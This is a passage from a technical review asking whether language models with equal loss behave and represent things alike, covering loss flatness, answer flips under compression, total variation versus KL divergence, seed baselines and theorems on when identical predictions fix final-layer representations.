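Liu and colleagues propose that the difference lies in how flat the loss is around the trained weights. If a small change to the weights hardly raises the loss, the model sits in a flat region. They measure this by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight:

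Tr(H) = Σ_i ∂²L/∂θ_i²

At a minimum of the loss, a smaller trace means that the surrounding region is flatter. The normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and scored 55.7% on a third task, while the adversarially trained one had a trace of 19.3 and scored 50.2%. Across model sizes on the grammar text, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

Ordinary training tends to find flat regions because the weights keep moving. Text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model has some loss on every batch, and each batch still changes the weights a little. These changes are largest in the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with a small learning rate, they make the weights drift along the set of minima towards flatter ones. This would explain why training after convergence helps. Larger models may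 benefit because a large network can reproduce any smaller one, so its flattest minimum is at least as flat as the smaller network's.

It is less clear why flatness should help with other tasks. Liu and colleagues prove a link only for a one-layer network that fills in a missing bracket in a balanced sequence. One zero-loss solution counts opening and closing brackets with two neurons, and another combines many random features whose contributions partly cancel. The counting solution is the flattest, and it transfers to a task about unbalanced sequences. The evidence from the larger experiments is correlational, and the adversarial objective could have damaged the activations and raised the trace separately.

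For fine-tuning, there is a more direct reason to care about flatness. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, and the gradient was close to zero beforehand, the loss on the original text rises by approximately

½ Δ^T H Δ

The same change to the weights raises the loss twice as much if the loss curves twice as steeply in that direction. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real text. It compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with sharpness-aware minimization, which calculates each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so steers training towards flat regions. Among 60-million-parameter models with the same loss before fine-tuning, those trained with sharpness-aware minimization forgot less afterwards.

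The method also worked on OLMo-2-1B, a published model with 1 billion parameters, when Watts and colleagues applied it only during an extra 50 billion tokens of training. Fine-tuning the resulting model on mathematics caused 31% less forgetting than fine-tuning a model trained with the standard recipe, and storing its weights in 4 bits caused 40% less. Watts and colleagues matched the two models by amount of training rather than by loss.

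A model with a higher loss can even perform better after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave a loss of 2.609, while 0.3 and 1.0 gave 2.621 and 2.706. After fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets, both higher-loss models did noticeably better on average than the 0.1 model, and the 0.3 model did best. Lower loss still tended to go with better results across their experiments, but the model with the lowest loss was not reliably the best.

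Geometric measures may help predict task performance even without fine-tuning. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) studied models trained with low-rank methods, which save memory by restricting the weights or their updates. Adding geometric measures to perplexity raised the correlation between predicted and actual task performance from 0.873 to 0.913.

### Many functions with the same minimal loss

Liu and colleagues' lookup table makes the same predictions as a perfect network and differs only inside. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that models in the saturation regime can also differ in what they output. A model's average divergence from the true distribution is

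Σ_c q(c) × KL(q(·|c) ‖ p(·|c))

where c runs over contexts, q is the true distribution and p is the model. Each context counts in proportion to its probability. If a context never occurs, the model can do anything there at no cost to its loss, and many different functions share the same minimum.

Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial language whose sentences are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They gave trained Transformers prompts that break this order, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed text had equal numbers of a's and b's. The training text doesn't show how to complete such prompts. Even so, normally trained models kept the numbers equal 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 seeds. Two other versions, trained with extra data that either encouraged or discouraged equal numbers, reached the same test loss but had very different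 success rates.

Contexts that are merely rare, like rare tokens, make almost as little difference to the loss. Reizinger and colleagues use this in a proof about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For a certain kind of artificial text, and for any tolerance above zero, they construct a model that diverges from the true distribution by no more than the tolerance but gives the wrong answer after a long series of examples. Any particular long prompt is so improbable that a wrong answer to it adds almost nothing to the loss.

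This argument concerns what the loss permits, and doesn't show that two architectures trained in the usual way will learn different functions. The most extreme behaviour in the experiment came from training designed to produce it. Real language models also haven't reached the saturation regime, though being further from the minimum loss doesn't guarantee that they learn the same function.

### A theorem about confident mistakes

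*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that a low loss on a text is compatible with an error in it. The theorem is about a Transformer that copies strings of zeros and ones and always outputs the bit it considers more probable. Its position encoding has to meet a technical condition, which most common ones do. Suppose that there is an endless string such that the model copies every initial stretch of it correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half. Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large N, there is a string of N bits that the model copies wrongly, although its average loss on that string is below

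−ln(1 − γ) + ε

For a model that is at least 99% confident, this bound is 0.01 nats plus ε. If the model is completely certain, the loss on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof takes a long string that the model copies correctly and flips one bit. An earlier theorem shows that such a Transformer is continuous, meaning that changing a small enough share of its input hardly changes its output probabilities. One bit in a very long string is a tiny share, so the model still writes out the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss on that bit is large but bounded, because numerical safeguards keep probabilities from reaching zero. Dividing it by N makes it negligible, and the loss on the other bits hardly changes.

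The paper tests this with a string of zeros and the same string with its last bit changed to a 1, using a small Transformer and Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. As the strings got longer, the probability of correctly copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the average losses on the two strings converged. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the copy too early.

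The theorem guarantees that at least one such string exists at every large enough length, but not that ordinary text contains similar strings. It compares one model's losses on two inputs, so it does not show that two models with equal average loss over a large corpus differ in accuracy. Because it relies on a property of Transformers, it also does not show whether fixed-state models make such mistakes more or less often.

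The same paper gives a simpler reason why equal loss need not mean equal accuracy, which doesn't depend on averaging over long texts. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence 1 − γ, and is right a share a of the time. Its loss is

−a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

A model that is 60% confident and right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.592 nats, the same as a model that is 80% confident and right 73.4% of the time. The second model makes more errors, but its loss is no higher because its confidence is closer to its accuracy.

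How well loss predicts performance seems to depend on how closely the inputs resemble the training data. In another experiment, a Transformer learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, checkpoints with lower loss tended to score better (the correlation between loss and score was −0.94). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the highest-scoring checkpoint had one of the highest losses.

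### How far the evidence conflicts

The evidence on the two sides mostly concerns different tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on short multiple-choice questions, using models without further training. The counterexamples above mostly involve linear probes on artificial text, performance after fine-tuning, or inputs unlike the training data. Equal loss may predict similar results on familiar kinds of questions but not in these other cases.

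Weight decay illustrates this. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on their curves, but they compared only settings of 0.033 and 0.1, before any fine-tuning. Han and colleagues found their improvements at 0.3 and above, after fine-tuning, so both results can be right.

A few findings conflict more directly. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) compares published checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on ordinary benchmarks. The loss falls quickly early in training, then abruptly starts falling more slowly. At the same loss, smaller models that had passed this point typically outperformed larger models that had not. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that model size makes no difference at equal loss. It is also the opposite of Liu and colleagues' finding that larger models do better, though it fits their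 finding that longer training helps.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two Transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 layers and the other with 256 layers half as wide. The 64-layer model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on later tasks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' models had at most 24 layers, so their curves may not hold for networks this deep.

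Part of the disagreement may also come from measuring loss in one case and accuracy in the other. If two models each give the correct answer a probability of 0.3, both have a task loss of 1.20 nats. But if the most probable wrong answer gets 0.25 from one model and 0.35 from the other, only the first model answers correctly. The smooth curves can also fit a model's loss well when the model performs poorly on the task, as they did for Mamba on ARC-Challenge, where its accuracy never rose above chance.

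The choice of tasks is the most important limitation for comparing softmax attention with fixed-state memory. None of the nine tests requires a model to find a fact in a long document, and the longest training texts had 3,076 tokens. Yet these architectures differ most on that kind of task. Allen-Zhu's two models had nearly equal perplexity but differed by 30 points in retrieval. The small effect of architecture in the loss-to-loss curves is therefore good evidence about short questions that a model can answer from what it learned in training, but not about tasks that depend on looking something up.

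## Equal scores with different answers

Two models with the same accuracy on a test may get different questions right. Accuracy compares each model's answers with the answer key, so equal accuracy cannot establish that the models give the same answers. That requires measuring their agreement, which compares their answers with each other and needs no answer key.

In this invented example, two models answer the same 1,000 questions:

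| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 620 | 80 | 700 |
| Model A wrong | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Both models score 70% on the 1,000-question test, but on 160 questions (16%) only one of them is right. With these scores, that share could be anywhere from 0%, if both models missed the same 300 questions, to 60%, if they missed none in common. The models may also give different wrong answers to the 220 questions they both miss. If they did so on half of these, their answers would differ on 27% of the test.

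Whether 16% is a lot depends on what chance would produce. If the models' errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the questions and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so their correctness would match on 58% and differ on 42%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure called error consistency that makes this correction:

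k = (observed match − match expected by chance) / (1 − match expected by chance)

The corrected agreement score is 0 if the two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if the models are right and wrong on the same questions. Here the observed agreement is 0.84 and unrelated errors would give 0.58, so the score is (0.84 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.62. The correction matters most when comparing pairs with different accuracies, because two models with unrelated errors would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if each scored 90%, but on only 50% if each scored 50%.

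### Flips, total variation and shared prefixes

Researchers use the word "flip" for an item on which two models' decisions differ, but they count flips differently. Some count only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, which gives 16% in the example. Others count every position in a text where the two models' most probable next tokens differ.

Both counts ignore how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that assign probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) to two options. They choose differently although they are nearly identical. Models with (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) make the same choice with very different confidence. Total variation (TV) uses the probabilities themselves:

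TV = ½ × Σ_v |p(v) − q(v)|

where p and q are the two models' distributions and v runs over the possible tokens. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. The first pair has a total variation of 0.02 and the second 0.48.

In the earlier example of "tea" and "coffee", the two models predicted (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). They had the same expected loss, but the KL divergence between them was 0.83 nats and the total variation distance was ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. On a long text made up of such contexts, their validation losses would be practically equal, although every position would be a flip.

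To compare two models token by token, researchers feed both the same fixed text and record each model's predictions at every position, a procedure called teacher forcing. If each model wrote its own text, one might continue with "tea" and the other with "coffee", and their later predictions would differ partly because the preceding words differed. Teacher forcing measures how often the models disagree, but not how disagreements build up when each model writes freely.

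### Flips in compressed models

Much of the evidence on flips comes from studies of compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely (quantization) or removes some of them (pruning). *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models quantized under six schemes with the originals on seven tests. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, but under five of the schemes many answers changed between right and wrong, with the share reaching 13.6%.

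The gains and losses nearly balance, which is surprising because a four-option question has three wrong answers and one right one, so random damage should spoil more answers than it repairs. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, this gap averaged 0.76 when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. When a wrong answer changes, it typically becomes right more than a third of the time, because the three remaining options aren't equally likely.

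Perplexity hides changes in the same way. Dutta and colleagues compared log-probabilities token by token on WikiText-2 and found that the compressed models' values looked like the originals' with roughly symmetric noise added, which averaging removes.

Singh found the same pattern in public evaluation records. Across 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one test, the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of questions whose correctness changed was 12%. In 145 of these comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, yet the median share was still 7.2%. In the most extreme case, an MMLU subject with 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

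The 7.2% figure isn't an estimate for compression in general, because exact ties are more likely on small tests and most of the records describe models that volunteers compressed in 2023. Newer models from a commercial publisher had about a third as many changed answers and about a third as much change in accuracy. In both groups, the median share of changed answers was about five times the median change in accuracy.

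### Why total variation predicts flips better than KL divergence

Reports on compressed models often give the KL divergence from the original instead of counting flips. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) tested how well KL divergence and other measures predict the number of flips, counting a flip whenever the most probable next token changed. The study covers 802 copies of 19 models, altered in nine ways, including rounding the weights, pruning, removing whole layers and adding random noise.

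The flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that roughly 4% of the top choices changed. For KL divergence, the relation is approximately

flip rate ≈ κ × √KL

where κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. A divergence of 0.01 nats could thus mean anything from 1.3% to 5.7% flips. Even for a single model, κ varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 between texts.

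The square root arises because KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two models are identical. Suppose an alteration moves every logit by a small amount, about ε. The change in the gap between the top two tokens is then proportional to ε, and so is the number of flips. Near its minimum, KL divergence grows with ε², so doubling the alteration doubles the flips and quadruples the divergence.

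The factor κ varies because reports average KL over tokens before taking the root. If every token in one text has a divergence of 0.01, the mean is 0.01 and its root is 0.1. If a quarter of the tokens in another text have a divergence of 0.04 and the rest have none, the mean and its root are the same, but the average of the individual roots is only 0.05. Since flips are roughly proportional to the individual roots, the second text would have about half as many. Felicio found this concentration on GSM8K, where models are nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens account for most of the divergence. On natural text the divergence was spread more evenly, so the same KL meant more flips.

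Total variation grows in proportion to ε at every token, so averaging it avoids this problem. A simple case shows why its ratio to flips is close to 1. Suppose that only two tokens compete, that the gap g between their log-probabilities is equally likely to take any value near zero, with a density of ρ positions per nat, and that an alteration moves each gap by a small amount d. A flip requires a gap below d that moves towards zero, and half of the gaps move that way, so the flip rate is ρd/2. The total variation at one position is about p(1 − p) × d, where p is the top token's probability. If the density stays the same for larger gaps, adding this up over all gaps also gives ρd/2, because the integral of p(1 − p) from g = 0 upwards is ½. In real text, large gaps are rarer than small ones, which lowers the total variation, but tokens outside the top two add to it, and these effects largely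 cancel.

This pattern holds on average, but single positions can be far from it. In the "tea" and "coffee" example, the ratio is 1/0.6, or 1.7, and for Goel and colleagues' nearly identical models it is 50. The average ratio can shift too. When Felicio tested three more models with predictions registered in advance, the median ratio for one of them on program code was 0.91.

Total variation is still much safer for comparing results from different reports. Felicio compared pairs of altered copies from different models and texts, choosing pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL divergence ranked 11% of these pairs wrongly, giving the smaller value to the copy with more flips, while total variation did so for 1%. Within one model and text, KL almost always ranked the copies correctly.

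### Distance does not say which model is better

Felicio also reports that two pruning methods moved Gemma 3 4B equally far from the original model on GSM8K, with a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and nearly the same flip rate. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of disagreements from their effect. If the correctness of two models differs on V of N questions, and the new model is the right one on a share f of those, then

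new score = reference score + V × (2f − 1) / N

In the 1,000-question example, V is 160 and f is 0.5, so the scores are equal. With the same 160 disagreements, the new model would be 3.2 percentage points ahead if f were 0.6 and 3.2 points behind if f were 0.4.

Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on tasks such as programming and mathematics. Across all versions of each model, those with a higher KL divergence from the original tended to have lower average scores (correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. For the Qwen versions in this range, divergence was still strongly correlated with the number of disagreements with the original (0.94), but it did little to predict whether those disagreements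 helped or hurt the score.

They had set the boundary of this range at the point where they could no longer detect the correlation, so finding none within it is partly circular. But when they took all versions with at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations were still only −0.07 and −0.23. With 18 and 22 versions, they could have missed a moderate correlation.

They also looked at programming problems that only one of two compressed models solved. The model whose predictions on the problem were closer to the original model's was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, no better than chance.

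A compressed model is supposed to imitate the original model. When a Transformer and a fixed-state model have equal scores, neither is the reference for the other, so a large distance between them doesn't show which is better.

### Models trained separately

The compression results are evidence about the measures, but they do not show how far architectures differ, because a compressed copy starts from its original's weights and two architectures trained from scratch share none. Flips and total variation might not even be nearly equal when the architectures differ. Felicio found that total variation predicted flips with an average error of 3.6% for 20 pairs of a larger and a smaller model, but both models in each pair came from the same family.

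Comparing next-token distributions requires the models to have the same vocabulary. If one tokenizer treats "Goblin" as a single token and the other splits it, the models' probabilities refer to different events. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, suggest converting the predictions to probabilities of bytes or words. Kishino and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the probabilities of whole texts. Answers to multiple-choice questions can also be compared with any tokenizer. As with validation loss, the cleanest solution is to give both architectures the same tokenizer. Li and Merrill came close to this by scoring Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on identical prefixes with closely matched tokenizers, but they compared the models' losses rather than their top choices.

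Two runs of the same architecture also disagree, so disagreement between architectures should be compared with that baseline. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but on two science tests, individual answers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Like error consistency, kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance would produce 25% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means the models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

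If D_AB is the average disagreement between runs of architectures A and B, and D_AA and D_BB are the averages between different seeds of each, a simple estimate of what architecture adds is

D_AB − (D_AA + D_BB) / 2

Suppose the two models in the 1,000-question example, A and B, have different architectures and differ in correctness on 16% of the questions. If two seeds of either architecture differ on 15%, the change in architecture adds only one percentage point of disagreement, whereas it adds 11 points if the seeds differ on 5%. Data order needs to be handled the same way in both comparisons. If A and B are trained on the same batches in the same order but the seeds of A are not, the seed baseline includes a source of disagreement that the comparison of A with B lacks.

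A baseline from one setting may not apply to another. Fehlauer and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the predictions of five runs with different random seeds at each model size. For a period early in training, every model's loss fell while the runs' predictions moved further apart. The larger models' predictions later converged again, but those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions differed most on rare tokens and on content words such as nouns. The same-architecture runs should therefore match the models under study in size and amount of training, and all the models should be scored on the same text.

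Kishino and colleagues estimate a divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte between seeds of a 410-million-parameter model, and a median of 2.2 between random pairs of published models of different types. The published models also differ in training data and fine-tuning, so it would be misleading to treat the larger figure as the effect of architecture.

Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to their design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines 2,485 pairs of models on the HELM benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, even if they came from different companies. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would pick the same one a third of the time. Training on similar text may lead models to favor some of the same wrong answers.

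Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, come closest to the comparison this question requires. They trained Transformer, Mamba and RWKV models with the same six seeds, tokenizer and batches in the same order. The models had 130 to 169 million parameters and were trained on about 2 billion tokens. From the 80th training step onwards, any two models' log-probabilities for the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether the models differed in seed or in architecture.

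This shows that largely the same words are easy or hard to predict across the architectures, but it is a lenient test of agreement. Word frequency, common word sequences and similarity to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, so any competent model would correlate with the others. Even with a correlation of 0.93, two models can differ considerably on the same word. If each model's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of about 1.1 nats, a factor of three in probability. The test words came from single sentences, which don't require long-range retrieval, where these architectures differ most. Michaelov and colleagues did not count how often the models' top choices differed, so how much of that disagreement is due to architecture remains unmeasured.

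## What a model's outputs reveal about its internals

Losses, scores and individual answers all compare models by their outputs. Two language models could give every token exactly the same probability after every possible text and still work differently, because different computations can have identical outputs. Under mild conditions, though, their final-layer representations would have to match up to a linear transformation. Separately trained models make at best similar predictions, in which case these representations may not match at all.

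### Different computations with identical outputs

A recurrent network applies the same rule, h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t), at every step to combine its memory with the next input. If it never runs for more than T steps, an engineer can copy the rule T times and make each copy a separate layer. This produces a feedforward network, in which information passes through each layer only once. The two networks give the same output for every input of up to T steps.

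A recurrent network and an unrolled one can both report whether a string of three bits contains an odd number of ones. The recurrent network has one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips whenever the next input is 1. The unrolled network has three layers, each of which flips the bit it receives if its own input is 1. The two networks agree on all eight strings, so testing them on three-bit strings can't distinguish them unless someone also changes their parts. If the recurrent network's rule is changed so that it never flips the bit, the network answers 0 to every string. The same change to the second layer of the unrolled network only makes it ignore the second bit.

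Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, apply this equivalence to a debate about consciousness. Some theories hold that a system with feedback can be conscious and a purely feedforward one cannot. Since both kinds of system could behave the same way, Doerig and colleagues conclude that these theories are either false or outside science. Defenders of one such theory, integrated information theory, dispute the conclusion but not the equivalence. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes a feedforward network that matches a recurrent one over at least four time steps by passing old states along chains of extra units. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* accepts that a feedforward system can reproduce the behaviour of any recurrent system that runs in discrete steps.

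According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, unrolling a network the size of the human brain over even a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources. It also notes that unrolled networks tend to behave differently from the originals when someone intervenes on them, as in the three-bit example.

Linear attention provides a case from language models themselves. Stack the queries, keys and values of all T tokens as the rows of three matrices, Q, K and V. As Lindqvist and Orvieto show, a simplified linear attention layer (without normalization or the rule that tokens can only look backwards) can then compute its output in two ways:

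(QK^T)V = Q(K^T V)

The results are equal because matrix multiplication is associative. On the left, the layer first computes a table of T × T scores, one for each pair of tokens, much as softmax attention does. On the right, it first compresses the whole text into a d × d matrix, where d is the length of a key, without scoring any pair. For T = 4,096 tokens and d = 128, the table has 16.8 million entries and the matrix has about 16,000. A researcher could read which tokens the layer attends to from the table, but would have to reconstruct the scores if the layer used the matrix.

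The equality still holds when tokens cannot attend to later tokens, but the matrix becomes a running sum. A computer rounds differently in the two orders, so the outputs can differ in the last digits. The two orders can count as two algorithms or as two ways of carrying out one, depending on how finely the researcher describes the steps.

In these examples, someone deliberately converted one computation into another. The examples don't show whether networks trained separately end up producing the same outputs with different internals.

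### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture.

One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and picked the most appealing, and the program made new ones by randomly changing or combining the networks behind them. The networks started small and gained units over many generations. The skull network's wiring was irregular, so Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that performs the same calculation. They then trained a second network with the same layered architecture, starting from random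 weights and using gradient descent for 100,000 steps, to reproduce the skull at 256 × 256 pixels. Its picture looks identical to the original.

The two networks' hidden units look very different. Because the only input is a position, a researcher can plot any unit's activation at every position as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the hidden layers contain a patchwork of many more patterns, and the two halves of the skull become symmetric only at the output.

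Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the bred network, one weight made the mouth taller or shorter and another made the skull wink. Most changes kept the face symmetric and recognizable. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke the symmetry. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the bred apple network moved the stem without altering the fruit, whereas weights that resized the apple in the trained network also altered its stem.

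Kumar and colleagues tested in two ways whether the trained network is just as orderly as the bred one, but along combinations of units instead of single units. They replotted each layer along its principal components, the combinations of units that vary most, and the patterns looked only slightly more organized. They also varied weights along random directions, which should not favour any particular choice of units. The trained network's picture still lost its structure, while the bred network's changed in an orderly way. Networks trained with ReLU units, a standard type, had similarly disorganized hidden layers.

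Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that features that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesize that conventional training also produces such representations in large language models, which could hurt generalization, creativity and later learning.

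Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models comes mostly from inconsistent answers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers to get nine things, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. It gave the same answers in all three trials of each question. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it could have learned either one general procedure for adding or just more separate ones. These examples are weaker evidence than the skull networks, because inconsistent answers can have many causes and the skull networks showed that disorder inside a network need not affect its answers.

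The skull experiment has several limitations:

- Each network learned one picture, and its training covered the whole picture. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might benefit more from representing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues suggest this experiment but did not run it.
- People chose the pictures in Picbreeder, and they tend to like symmetry. The bred network therefore shows that a more orderly solution exists, not that ordinary training would ever reach it.
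- The judgement that a change is meaningful comes mostly from looking at images. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples in the paper to show both networks at their best, though they also published the complete set.

The two skull networks have the same architecture and draw the same picture but differ internally, so networks don't need different architectures to have different internals. The experiment doesn't measure how much changing the architecture would add to the difference.

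### When identical predictions fix the final layer

Language models have a property that the skull networks lack. At the last step, the model turns the text x into a final vector f(x) with d dimensions. It also has an output vector g(y) for each token y. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_z exp(f(x) · g(z)), with z running over all tokens

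Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, present a theorem about models of this form, which combines results from several earlier papers. Suppose that models A and B give every token the same probability after every text, and that A meets a diversity condition described below. Then there is an invertible matrix W such that, for every text x,

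f_A(x) = W f_B(x)

The proof is short. Choose a reference token y_0 and compare the log-probability of another token with it. The denominator of the softmax cancels, which leaves

ln p(y | x) − ln p(y_0 | x) = f(x) · [g(y) − g(y_0)]

Each such comparison is one linear equation for the d unknown numbers in f(x). If d tokens give independent equations, they determine f(x). The d differences g(y) − g(y_0) form the columns of a matrix G. Since the two models have equal probabilities, G_A^T f_A(x) = G_B^T f_B(x), so f_A(x) = W f_B(x), where W = (G_A^T)^(−1) G_B^T. W is the same for every text because the output vectors don't depend on the text.

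The diversity condition requires the differences between output vectors to span all d dimensions, and the differences between final vectors to do the same. The first requirement ensures that G_A is invertible, and the second ensures that W is. Nielsen and colleagues consider the condition easy to satisfy for language models, which have far more tokens (about 50,000 in GPT-2) than dimensions.

A model's predictions can determine its final vectors at best up to a single invertible linear transformation. Multiplying every final vector by an invertible matrix W and every output vector by the inverse transpose of W leaves all the inner products, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Two models with identical predictions can therefore have different individual units in the final layer.

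A linear transformation preserves whatever a linear probe can extract. If a probe with weights w computes w · f_A(x) to tell whether a statement is true, a probe on model B with weights W^T w gets the same number. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes a more general version in which, under specific conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none.

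This does not conflict with Liu and colleagues' imaginary lookup table, which made perfect predictions but had activations that were less useful to probes than a trained model's. The theorem doesn't apply to the table because the table's activations are the probabilities themselves, not vectors whose inner products are logits. It doesn't apply to the skull networks either, because they have no softmax, and three colour values per pixel can determine at most three directions in the last hidden layer.

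The theorem applies across architectures. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that the network that computes f can have any design and any number of layers. If a Transformer and a fixed-state model made exactly the same predictions, their final vectors would be the same up to W.

### Nearly identical predictions

Separately trained models almost never have exactly equal probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal predictions imply nearly matching representations. The 2025 paper proves that a small KL divergence does not guarantee this. If the number of tokens is at least d + 1 and d is at least 2, then for any ε > 0 there are two models with an average KL divergence of at most ε whose final vectors are far from linearly related.

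A simple example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose the final vectors have two dimensions and there are four tokens. In model A, the output vector of "cat" points right, "dog" up, "fox" left and "owl" down. The final vector of each text points roughly towards the output vector of the token the model predicts.

Model B swaps the output vectors of "fox" and "owl", so the "fox" vector points down and the "owl" vector points left. In texts where "fox" is the expected next token, the final vector rotates a quarter turn along with the "fox" vector, and in texts where "owl" is expected, it rotates a quarter turn the other way. The final vectors of texts where "cat" or "dog" is expected stay the same. Every final vector keeps its length and its angle to the expected token's vector, so both models predict the same token with the same confidence.

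No linear transformation turns A's final vectors into B's. The "cat" and "dog" vectors are the same in both models, and in two dimensions, a linear transformation that keeps those two fixed must keep every vector fixed. But the "fox" and "owl" vectors differ between the models.

The predictions differ only in the less likely tokens. Take a text whose final vector in model A has length 1 and points left, tilted 30 degrees upwards. Both models predict "fox", but the second choice is "dog" in A and "owl" in B. Making all the output vectors longer increases the gaps between logits, so almost all the probability goes to "fox" and the disagreement about second place hardly matters:

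| Length of the output vectors | Probability of "fox" in both models | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.8% | 0.97 |
| 18 | 99.9% | 0.034 |
| 30 | 99.998% | 0.0007 |

The final vectors are the same in all three rows, so the two models' representations remain just as different while their predictions converge.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of models built on this principle. As the length of the output vectors increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation, a similarity score that is 1 when a linear transformation relates two sets of vectors, never exceeded 0.001.

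A corollary shows that when each input in a dataset has only one correct label, two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss on that data and still have final vectors that are far from linearly related. Equal losses therefore don't guarantee matching representations, even near the lowest possible loss.

### Two image classifiers with the same loss

To see whether such rearrangements happen in ordinary training, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They gave the networks two-dimensional final vectors, so the arrangement can be plotted. Images of the same category formed a cluster, and some categories, such as trucks and automobiles, had adjacent clusters in every training run.

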